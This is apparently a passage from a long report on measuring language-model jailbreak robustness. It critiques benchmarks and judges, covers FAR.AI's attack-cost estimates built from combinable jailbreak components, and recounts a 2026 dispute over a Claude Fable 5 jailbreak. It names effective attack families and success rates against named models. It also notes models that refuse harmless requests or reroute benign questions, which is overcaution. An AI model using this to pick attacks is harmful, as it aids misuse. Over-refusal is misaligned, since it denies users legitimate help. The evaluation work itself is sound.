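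Beyer and colleagues also compared two common judges on 5.27 million responses. The ASRs differed by up to 25 percentage points depending on the attack and up to 24 depending on the model. They then examined OpenAI's comparison of its o1 model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. They estimated the scores from a published chart and took the human ratings from the OpenAI paper's appendix.

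| Who judged the responses | o1 resisted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
| People | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two models were equally robust. The automated judge made the difference look almost certain, but the human ratings are compatible with no difference. The judge had underrated Claude by 11 points but o1 by only 4.5. Beyer and colleagues still accept the OpenAI paper's main finding because it also rests on larger internal tests.

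If the true gap is two points, a laboratory would need about 3,200 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it with the test that Beyer and colleagues used. That test treats the two sets of responses as unrelated, but both models answered the same requests, so a paired comparison could probably detect the gap with fewer.

Beyer and colleagues also present arguments against their own position. Attacks on language models can take hundreds of thousands of queries per request, so requiring large test sets would exclude many university researchers, and 50 requests are enough if the effect is large. Image generation improved quickly even though its quality measures were flawed. These are good reasons to tolerate noisy tests in exploratory research, where a mistake wastes some time. They are less persuasive for a certificate, which other people will rely on without repeating the test.

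A certifier can make later corrections possible by requiring the laboratory to save every response and the settings that produced it. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the records from earlier studies weren't detailed enough for them to recalculate the rates. With complete records, another laboratory could apply a better judge or count a different number of tries without attacking the system again.

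### When no rate is needed

Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to red teaming that only looks for failures. Such testing doesn't need a distribution of goals, a large sample or an estimate of the judge's error rates. One harmful response, confirmed by someone competent to assess it, can refute a claim that a safeguard never fails, and it may show the developer what to fix.

It can't refute a claim that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time, and supporting that claim takes much more work. With requests drawn at random from the intended population, a laboratory would need about 300 attacks without one real success to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. A judge that wrongly counts 5.8% of failed attacks as successes would report about 17 successes in those 300, and people would have to read all 17 before the laboratory could say that the system had passed.

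## The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

Attack success rates are easier to compare when one organisation measures every system with the same requests, attacks and judge. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, has built a jailbreak benchmark this way. Its testers send a system harmful requests in plain language and grade the responses. They then apply a fixed set of attacks to the same requests, grade the new responses by the same criteria, and report how much the system's safety has dropped.

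### The first version

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, call the drop the Resilience Gap:

$$\text{drop}=\text{safe rate on plain requests}-\text{safe rate under attack}$$

In MLCommons' example, a system responds safely 80% of the time normally and 60% under attack, a drop of 20 percentage points. Each system also gets a grade for each condition. Most grades depend on how the system's share of unsafe responses compares with a reference system's. The last column shows the cut-offs from the results page, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.

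| Grade | Unsafe responses, compared with the reference system | Unsafe responses in the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fixed limit, whatever the reference | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to half as many | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times as many | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times as many | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | At least three times as many | Over 46.3% |

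The system in the example would fall from Good to Fair. "Good" is a relative grade, so a system could receive it while responding unsafely to more than a fifth of the requests.

For the first version (0.5), Goel and colleagues tested 39 text systems on 1,200 requests in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to privacy. They also tested five systems that accept images, using 400 requests in five categories and only two attacks. To judge the text systems, they used a single language model chosen from five candidates. They preferred false alarms to misses, and on responses with known labels the judge missed 17.1% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the safe ones.

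Under attack, the text systems' average safe rate fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, and 35 of the 39 received a lower grade. The image systems' average fell from 83.3% to 58.0%. MLCommons kept the systems anonymous because it regarded this version as a trial of the method.

The size of the drop depended heavily on the choice of attacks. Goel and colleagues gave every attack equal weight, although the strongest ones greatly reduced safety and the weakest had almost no effect. Suppose one attack cuts the safe rate by 40 points and another does nothing, so the average drop is 20 points. Adding two more useless attacks lowers the average to 10, but an attacker can still use the first one. Robust accuracy for image classifiers doesn't have this problem, because it counts an image as a failure if any attack succeeds.

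### Why an unsafe system can show a small drop

A system that already gives many unsafe responses has fewer safe ones to lose. Take two systems that each receive 100 plain requests and then 100 attacked versions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to plain requests | 95 | 40 |
| Safe responses under attack | 70 | 28 |
| Drop | 25 points | 12 points |
| Drop as a share of the original safe responses | 26% | 30% |

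System B's drop is less than half of system A's, but under attack system B gives 72 unsafe responses and system A gives 30. The same thing happened in the first version's results, where sexual content had the smallest drop of the 12 categories, at 6.4 points, but the lowest safe rate both before and after the attacks.

The drop can also hide changes in both directions. An attack may make some safe responses unsafe while confusing the model into responding safely to requests it had answered unsafely. If the same number of responses change each way, the drop is zero.

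Goel and colleagues intended companies to use the benchmark within ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. For example, a company could set the largest drop it will accept in each hazard category before releasing a product. If its only condition were a limit of 20 points, it would reject system A and release system B, so it also needs a limit on unsafe responses under attack. Goel and colleagues added that the benchmark doesn't assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. MLCommons warned that the judge made too many errors for high-stakes decisions.

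### Version 1.0

MLCommons had planned the full release for early 2026 (*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*), but it came out in October with *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which reports results for eight named systems. The results don't cover images or multi-turn conversations.

| | Version 0.5, October 2025 | Version 1.0, October 2026 |
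|---|---|---|
| Text systems | 39, anonymous | 8, named |
| Hazard categories | 12 | 11 |
| Plain requests | 1,200 | 264 |
| Judge | One model | Several models working in stages |
| Unsafe responses the judge missed | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Safe responses the judge flagged | 29.7% | 37.9% |
| Average drop | 19.8 points | 7.6 points |

The smaller drop doesn't show that models have become safer, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed. The three smaller models in version 1.0 still dropped by about 21 points on average.

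The new judge first checks for a refusal and decodes any disguised text. It then gives the response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. In most categories, a response that scores 2 on either scale counts as unsafe. The judge can therefore catch a response that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it.

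Maple and colleagues also chose the attacks more systematically, using an eight-category classification of jailbreaks. They used 12 attacks but excluded one from the results because the judge couldn't assess its responses properly. Role-play and template attacks worked best, producing unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, compared with about 12% to 15% for attacks that encode or slightly alter the text.

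Three large models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses to attacks than to plain requests. They may have recognised the attacks and refused, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their responses. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which explanation is right. If the models didn't understand the requests, a more capable successor could be easier to jailbreak.

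Four of the hazard categories show how much the drop depends on the starting point:

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% | 15.1 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% | 14.2 points |
| Intellectual property | 14.1% | 22.7% | 8.6 points |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% | −2.6 points |

Under attack, the results for all 11 categories are within eight points of each other, so the drops differ mostly because the results on plain requests differ. Those plain-request results come from only 192 responses per category (24 requests to each of eight systems), so the 1.6% for violent crimes represents three responses.

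The plain requests are also an unusual selection. Maple and colleagues began with about 12,000 and kept only those that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of 12 systems. This removed every request that all 12 had handled safely, although such requests leave the most room for safety to drop under attack. From the remainder, they favoured requests that most systems had handled safely. The overall unsafe rate of 11.1% on plain requests is therefore not an estimate of how often models respond unsafely to harmful requests in general.

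The judge's published error rates don't fit the results either. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses should report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, even for systems that never respond unsafely. Yet the reported rate under attack was 18.7%. The 859 responses on which Maple and colleagues measured those errors must have differed from the benchmark's own responses, perhaps by being harder to judge, so nobody can use the error rates to correct the scores.

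Maple and colleagues expect the relative grades to cancel part of the judge's error, because every system is compared with the same reference. But dividing one rate by another doesn't remove false alarms. Suppose 2% of the reference system's responses are unsafe and another system's rate is 8%, four times as high, which would earn a Poor grade. If the judge catches every unsafe response but also flags 10% of the safe ones, the measured rates are 11.8% and 17.2%. The second system's rate then appears to be only 1.46 times the reference's, which earns a Good grade.

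### What makes the test repeatable

Each version of the benchmark uses the same fixed requests, attacks and judge for every system. Each attack is a single message with no earlier conversation. Maple and colleagues record the model versions, settings, software and dates, so MLCommons can rerun the test and look for the cause if the result changes.

MLCommons also published its procedure for choosing systems. It ranked models with downloadable parameters by the previous month's downloads and took at most one per company in each of two size classes. This makes it harder to pick systems that will produce a particular result.

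One mistake shows why such records matter. Maple and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 7B to write prompts for one attack and tune the settings of others, then tested the same model. They noticed the overlap only after running the test. The attacks may have suited that model unusually well, so the test may overstate its drop. They calculated that removing the attack Qwen had helped to write wouldn't change its grade.

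Another laboratory can download the models and read the scoring rules, but it can't get the attack prompts or the judge's exact configuration, so it could build a similar benchmark but couldn't rerun this one. Maple and colleagues themselves sometimes failed to reproduce the published success rates of other people's attacks, partly because papers define success differently.

### Sealed and public test items

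MLCommons keeps the attack prompts secret so that developers can't train models on them and criminals can't copy them. But the plain requests in version 1.0 are public. They came from the practice set of AILuminate, the consortium's benchmark for ordinary safety, which also has a private official set. If a developer trained a model to refuse those requests, the model's safe rate before the attacks would rise, and the measured drop could grow even though the model had become no easier to jailbreak. MLCommons plans to use the private set in version 1.1.

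Anyone can check a public test, but it may stop being informative. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page marks that public set of 400 harmful requests as saturated, based on plain requests to 81 models, meaning the scores are too close to the limit to separate the models well. Either training on the test or real improvement can cause this, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone. Some testers are moving to private items. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, now bases 60% of its main capability index on tests with private questions or answers.

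Because the attack prompts are secret, readers of the published results couldn't find a serious error in them. MLCommons keeps the full records for authorised auditors and researchers, and one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code. That is useful, but a certifier would want a reviewer from outside the consortium.

MLCommons also withholds each system's results by hazard. Maple and colleagues decided that such sensitive figures need margins of error that account for the judge's mistakes, and they can't yet calculate those margins. A hospital or school therefore can't look up how any one of the eight models performs on self-harm.

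### Patched attacks and changing models

MLCommons takes its attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and some of the attacks are several years old. Keeping the final selection secret gives limited protection, because a developer can train a model against all the well-known attacks.

Maple and colleagues expect developers to do this by teaching models to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, even if the request inside it is harmless. The benchmark contains no harmless requests, so it wouldn't measure how often ordinary users are wrongly refused, and a system that refused everything would get the highest score. A new disguise might still work, and attackers did much better against the twelve defences retested in 2025 when they adapted their attacks to the system.

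Attackers can also spread a request over several messages. In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single-message attacks with longer conversations on 15 models. The attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% against Gemini 3 Pro. Against some other models, longer conversations succeeded less often than single messages, so evaluators can't simply adjust a single-message score upwards.

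Hosted models also change without notice, so a grade for one may be out of date within a day. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports scores that shift from one day to the next and cites this as evidence that companies are modifying their safeguards.

MLCommons avoids some of this by testing models with downloadable parameters, since a saved copy doesn't change. But it ran them through a hosting company, Together AI, and lost two of the ten chosen systems because of changes to the company's service. Testing only downloadable models also excludes the leading closed models, which MLCommons has postponed to a later version.

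### Two later public measures

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, does cover closed models. Gray Swan keeps its test items private and collects attacks through public contests. The main measure for its chemical and biological tests is the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the chemical and biological figures were 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Unlike the MLCommons drop, this measure can't look good just because a model was unsafe to begin with. But it is a poor guide to the risk from a persistent attacker. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, 100 attempts would produce at least one break 76% of the time, though the real figure is probably lower because requests differ in difficulty. Gray Swan also reports the share of attempts that succeeded in each contest, which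 in late November ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. As with earlier contests, those rates also depend on who took part.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index on 1 December. Its headline score is a different measure, a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. Refusals have more weight, but a model can't get full marks by refusing everything. Very different models can get the same score. If refusals counted twice as much, a model that refused every harmful request but answered only 70% of harmless ones would score 90, and so would one that answered every harmless request but refused only 85% of harmful ones. Four of the index's five parts come from public tests, and the fifth checks whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. Artificial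 Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open models without any safety filters, so the index compares some complete products with models alone. One of the public tests is FORTRESS. On its original leaderboard, Scale Labs counts the result as harmless when a filter blocks a harmful prompt, but doesn't count a refusal when a filter blocks a harmless one. A filter that blocked every prompt would therefore get a perfect score on both measures. Artificial Analysis uses its own version of FORTRESS, which may treat blocked prompts differently.

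## The FAR.AI leaderboard: robustness as the cost of an attack

Gray Swan's tracker estimates how often a single attempt breaks a model, but someone planning to misuse a model would care more about the total cost of breaking it. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, published its *AI Security Leaderboard*, which ranks four leading closed models by the estimated amount an attacker would have to spend on queries to find a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is one that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

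### 1,500 attacks on four models

FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks from research papers, code repositories and online communities, and added a few of its own. Some frame the harmful request as part of another task, while others add to the framing, disguise the text or follow up on the model's first answer. The blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations. FAR.AI drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from blocks that tend to work. The red-teamer didn't tailor these 500 to any particular model or domain.

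In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, explained that most of the blocks fail on their own. He compared many of the most effective ones to social engineering, the tricks that fraudsters use on people.

The harmful requests cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain has 72 requests. Half ask for specialised technical information without giving a purpose, and half make the harmful purpose plain. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

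Trying every attack on every request would have taken more than two million attempts, so FAR.AI tested in three stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept the attack only in domains where at least four attempts succeeded. It then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, again requiring success on at least half, and finally on the full 72. The first stage loses few good attacks. If attempts are independent, an attack with a true success rate of 75% passes that stage 97% of the time, and one with a rate of 25% passes 11% of the time.

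| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 are average costs per jailbreak, calculated by dividing what FAR.AI spent on querying each model by the number of jailbreaks it found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. FAR.AI found only 18 jailbreaks for Gemini, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 28 jailbreaks per 1,000 attacks, and the average cost could be between $180 and $440. Grok's interval is 50 to 80 per 1,000, so chance doesn't explain the difference between the two models. An interval would mean much less for the expert-guided attacks, because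 one person chose them and another expert might have chosen differently.

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, and the jailbreaks it did find tended to work in only one domain. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is therefore wrong to present the $58 as the cost of an attack on Grok that works in every domain tested.

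The biology result probably reflects the order in which companies hardened their models. Gleave said developers started with biological misuse, partly because the line between harmful and harmless requests is clearer there. When FAR.AI sent the requests without any jailbreak, Gemini's service blocked nearly all the biology ones before they reached the model, but almost none of the others. Grok also improved in biology, where expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5.

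The same baseline test shows that the attacks succeeded because of the jailbreaks. FAR.AI sent each of the 360 plain requests ten times. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them, and each of the other models did so for at most one.

Claude Fable 5's service blocked every plain request in the test. But FAR.AI sent no harmless requests, so the leaderboard doesn't measure how often its filters interfere with ordinary use. Gleave said that when he asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, the service treated it as a biology question and switched him to a weaker model.

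### The judge and the 75% threshold

FAR.AI's judge is a language model that gives each response three scores: how far it complies, how relevant it is to the attacker's goal, and how many points it covers from a list written for that request. A response has to pass on all three, which guards against counting answers that sound cooperative but contain only safety advice.

To check the judge, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and from older models by the other three companies. They disagreed with the judge on 84. Reviewers then rechecked those 84 without seeing the earlier verdicts and agreed with the judge on 18, which lowered its miss rate from 28.5% to the final 23.6%. Because they reviewed only the disagreements, the review could raise the judge's measured accuracy but not lower it.

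False alarms can hardly affect the count of universal jailbreaks, because they are rare and the judge would have to make dozens of them on the same attack to reach the threshold of 54 out of 72. Misses matter much more. The judge missed 24.7% of the real jailbreaks in the Gemini sample. If that rate applied to every attack, an attack that worked on every request would score about 75% on average, right at the threshold, and would fall short about half the time.

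The judge missed a third of real jailbreaks in biology, so even a perfect attack would score about 67% and usually not count as universal. The judge may therefore have missed some universal jailbreaks, although it did detect the ten for Grok 4.3. FAR.AI acknowledges that the real counts for Grok and Gemini are probably higher than the published ones.

The judge also doesn't check whether an answer is correct. FAR.AI built the lists of expected points from the answers of another jailbroken model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the lists could contain that model's mistakes. Jailbreaks can make a model less accurate. Gleave cited an experiment at ETH Zurich in which accuracy on mathematics questions fell by up to 92%, but also newer work from Anthropic that found almost no loss in recent models. He concluded that developers shouldn't rely on this loss of accuracy for safety.

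### From a count to a price

An average over 63 jailbreaks is an odd measure of an attacker's costs, because the attacker needs only one. In an appendix, FAR.AI therefore models an attacker who works through random candidates one at a time. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than four. The rest get a longer test of 103 requests in total, and the attacker stops at the first candidate that succeeds on at least 75% of them. The expected cost is:

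$$\text{cost}=c\,\big[8+s\,(103-8)\big]\times\frac{V}{\sum_v w_v}\times\frac{N_{\text{ind}}}{N_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here *c* is the price of one attempt and *s* is the share of candidates that survive the first eight requests. The first part of the formula is therefore the average cost of testing a candidate. *V* is the number of candidates, and *w_v* is the chance that candidate *v* passes both tests. Dividing *V* by the sum of these chances gives the number of candidates the attacker can expect to try. The last fraction corrects for near-duplicates.

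Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of candidates pass the first test and 2% pass both. Testing a candidate then takes 17.5 attempts on average and costs about 88 cents. The attacker needs to test 50 candidates on average, so the expected cost is about $44 before the correction.

The figure of 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. It is the number of requests needed to tell an attack with an 85% success rate from one with a 75% rate, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker attack and a 20% risk of rejecting the stronger one.

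With this model, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. Skipping the eight-request test would make the search roughly five to eleven times more expensive.

The two ways of calculating cost produce the same ranking of models but different rankings of domains. In its launch post, FAR.AI names cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. In the appendix, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which random search broke Grok. A company deciding what to fix first would set opposite priorities depending on which figures it used.

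### Correcting for near-duplicates

Ten working jailbreaks may be ten different weaknesses or ten versions of one. FAR.AI measures the overlap between two attacks, *ρ*, as the number of building blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any that every attack uses. It then calculates two effective numbers of successful attacks:

$$N_{\text{ind}}=\frac{\left(\sum_v w_v\right)^2}{\sum_v w_v^2}\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_v w_v\right)^2}{\sum_{u,v} w_u\,\rho_{uv}\,w_v}$$

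The first number ignores overlap between attacks, while the second gives overlapping attacks less weight. For ten equally good attacks with no overlap, both numbers are 10, so the correction leaves the estimated cost unchanged. If every pair has an overlap of 0.5, the second number falls to 1.8 and the estimated cost rises 5.5-fold.

That increase is hard to justify as an estimate of this attacker's costs, because someone who draws candidates at random will find one of ten similar jailbreaks as quickly as one of ten unrelated ones. The overlap matters for defense, since the developer might be able to block all ten similar jailbreaks with one fix. It would be clearer to report the number of distinct weaknesses separately and leave it out of the price.

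FAR.AI also varied the assumptions in its cost model. When it varied the length of the first test from one request to 30, Gemini's median cost across the five domains ranged from $285 to $979, and Grok's from $122 to $323. Grok remained the cheapest to break under every setting, followed by Gemini. Oddly, the estimated cost falls as the definition of "universal" gets stricter, because the longer test then needs fewer requests.

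This analysis shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the details of the formula. But all the calculations use the same test results, so the analysis can't show whether another set of attacks would produce the same ranking.

### What zero breaks can prove

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, there were no jailbreaks to divide the spending by. FAR.AI used the rule of three instead. If a share *p* of all possible candidates works, the chance that *n* random ones all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

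$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 failures, up to 0.3% of candidates, or one in 333, could still work. At that rate, an attacker would need 333 candidates on average. If the true share is smaller, the attacker needs more, and if it is zero, no amount of money will be enough. The test therefore gives a minimum for the expected cost but no maximum.

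FAR.AI writes that an attacker "will have to spend at least" $14,200, but this minimum is an average over many attackers. At a success rate of one in 333, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding a jailbreak within the first 100 candidates. The rule also covers only random combinations of these 67 building blocks, so a thousand failures provide no evidence about a technique that isn't among them.

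The $14,200 minimum looks too high. FAR.AI gives the same minimum for an attacker who starts with the eight-request test and for one who runs all 103 requests on every candidate. Against a very robust model, almost every candidate should fail the eight-request test, so the attacker who starts with it would pay for eight requests per candidate instead of 103. By FAR.AI's formula, the minimum would then be about $1,100. That is five to eleven times Grok's modelled cost, while FAR.AI reports a gap of more than a hundredfold. The true gap could still be far larger than either figure, because both use only a minimum for the stronger models.

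### A standard that models can only fail

FAR.AI set a pass mark for the test, called the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a developer must deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found jailbreak of the tested kinds reliably gets operational help in the five domains. FAR.AI argues that this is fair because other companies already use and have publicly described defences that meet the standard, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs and monitoring of its reasoning.

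A failure is strong evidence that a model is vulnerable, because FAR.AI has the jailbreak and can run it again, and the developer can't object that the attack was exotic. A pass means only that this search found nothing, and FAR.AI says that a pass doesn't certify a model as secure.

A pass may not be repeatable either. If one in 1,000 random combinations worked against a model, a fresh draw of 1,000 would contain no working combination 37% of the time, so the model would pass in some laboratories and fail in others.

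The test also excludes adaptive attacks, which repeatedly query the target and adjust to its responses. FAR.AI calls these attacks "dynamic". The test allows scripted follow-up messages because they stay the same whatever the model answers. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because an adaptive search is affordable for a handful of requests but not for 1,500 attacks in five domains. Gleave added that FAR.AI wanted a minimum that any model should meet, not the hardest possible test.

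This decision doesn't weaken the verdicts on Grok and Gemini, since an adaptive attacker could only do better, but it makes the zeros much less informative. GPT-5 Mini, for example, looked perfectly secure under a fixed attack until Nasr and colleagues tried an adaptive one. Gleave said that FAR.AI's experts can find universal jailbreaks for models like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that this takes on the order of weeks.

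FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. The requirement would work well for excluding weak products, as long as nobody treats a pass as approval.

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as companies release new models, and to add a section on models with downloadable parameters, which need a different standard because attackers can change the model itself. Gleave said none of these models has taken his team more than a few hours to jailbreak. The July edition predates Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Gray Swan has since tested. Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests cover 54 models, but they measure the chance of a break per attempt. To convert that into FAR.AI's dollars, we would need to know the price of an attempt and how much success varies between requests.

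### Computing operations and expert hours

Ehghaghi and colleagues count the arithmetic operations an attack needs before it has succeeded on 50% of requests, rather than its price, which changes whenever a company changes its rates. They estimate the operations for one pass through a model as twice its number of parameters times the number of tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters and an answer of 250 tokens, this is 3.5 trillion operations.

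FAR.AI's results for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, show that success rates can hide differences in how much computation attacks need. An attack that tries ready-made templates reached a 50% success rate after 22.8 trillion operations. One in which a second language model rewrites the request needed 38.9 trillion, and the GCG gradient attack needed 399.7 trillion because it scores 128 candidate strings at every step. After ten steps, the template attack had succeeded on 94% of requests and the rewriting attack on 97%. The rewriting attack therefore looks slightly stronger by success rate, though it needed 70% more operations to reach 50%.

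Counting operations lets researchers compare very different attacks on any hardware, but the totals Ehghaghi and colleagues published seem to leave out the judge, which their formula includes. With the model and text lengths they give, judging one response should take about 32 trillion operations, more than the 22.8 trillion they report for the whole template attack. Outsiders can't do the calculation for a closed model, because its developer doesn't publish the number of parameters. The method also doesn't count the time a person spent thinking of the templates.

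The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find a biological-misuse jailbreak between two models released six months apart. Xander Davies of the institute said in a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that the first model took about ten minutes and the second more than seven hours. The institute's team has broken every model it has tried.

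Attack time also varied within a single model. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' targeted work on safeguards and only a little to models becoming more capable. The leaderboard fits this explanation, since Grok and Gemini did much better in biology than in other areas.

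Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". In his own example, the team spent the ten minutes applying a public jailbreak it already knew, while the seven hours included finding a method. Part of the 40-fold increase may reflect this difference.

### When the method is already known

The same problem affects every measure of effort. FAR.AI's $58 is what a search costs someone who already has the building blocks, software, judge and test requests. It doesn't include the staff time spent making them, so the first attacker to try this would pay far more.

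The attacker's skill also changes the price. To find a universal jailbreak for Grok, an attacker would need to try about 16 random candidates but only 1.3 expert-guided ones. For Gemini, the figures are 56 and 2.2. Gemini is therefore 3.5 times harder to break than Grok for an attacker searching at random, but only 1.7 times harder for one with the red-teamer's experience. FAR.AI is right that its prices are useful mainly for comparing models, but the ratios between models' prices also depend on the attacker's skill.

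The ranking of the models is more reliable. Grok was easier to break than Gemini under both searches, and random and expert-guided attacks largely did best in the same domains. But both searches built their attacks from the same components, so an adaptive attacker could still produce a different ranking, as happened with the web-browsing agents in *BrowseSafe++*.

Once someone shares a working jailbreak, other attackers avoid the cost of finding it and pay only for the queries. FAR.AI demonstrated this in May 2026 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose parameters anyone can download. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak written for the previous model worked on the new one without changes.

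The price can also go back up. Gleave compares jailbreaks for the best-defended models to zero-days, software flaws that the vendor doesn't know about. An attacker can use such a jailbreak quietly for a while, but heavy use gets noticed, and the developer can retrain an external filter quickly and cheaply. FAR.AI gave developers the full details of its attacks before publication. If they block those combinations, running the same 1,500 attacks again would produce a higher price, even if new combinations still worked as well as before.

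Cost is still a useful measure, although the objection is correct about the dollar figures. A model that anyone with $300 and a public toolkit can break is riskier than one that takes experts weeks, even though an attacker with unlimited resources would break both. A certifier using cost would need to hold the toolkit, the attacker's skill and the date constant, and report the cost of finding an attack separately from the cost of reusing it. Security certification already has a broader score, called attack potential, which counts skill and access as well as effort.

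## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak dispute and severity scoring

FAR.AI's prices measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, but not how much harm it enables. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the harm from a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and two of Anthropic's models went offline for more than two weeks. In response, Anthropic proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks.

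### The order of 12 June and its withdrawal

The US Commerce Department acted only a few days after Fable 5's release. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), Amazon researchers had allegedly bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and write exploits, the code an intruder uses to take advantage of them.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. The ban applied inside the United States too, because export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as a "deemed export". Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

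The US government cited national security, but Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic attributed the order to a "misunderstanding". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company described the government's case as "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

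Anthropic then tried the reported demonstrations on other models. Resilient Cyber reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce them. Anthropic called the bypass a borderline case of routine defensive work. It also trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI confirmed that figure, but the figure is weak evidence that the filter would block variations on the technique.

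On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back the next day. Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* adds that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments.

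Neither explanation settles whether the original jailbreak was dangerous. The government may have changed its mind about the risk, or it may have still believed in the risk but accepted new safeguards against it. Its concern may also have extended beyond this jailbreak, since DW reports that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Harm compared with what?

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the facts, such as how narrow the jailbreak was. They also seem to have used different baselines. According to Resilient Cyber, the government worried that someone could jailbreak a leading model into producing offensive cyber capabilities. Anthropic asked what the jailbreak gave an attacker that other models didn't.

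Suppose an expert using ordinary tools without AI can find 20 of 100 hidden flaws in a week. The same expert finds 50 with AI models already on the market and 55 with a newly jailbroken model. The jailbroken model therefore helps the expert find 35 more flaws than with no AI and five more than with existing models. Both figures are correct, and a government and a developer could each cite a different one in good faith.

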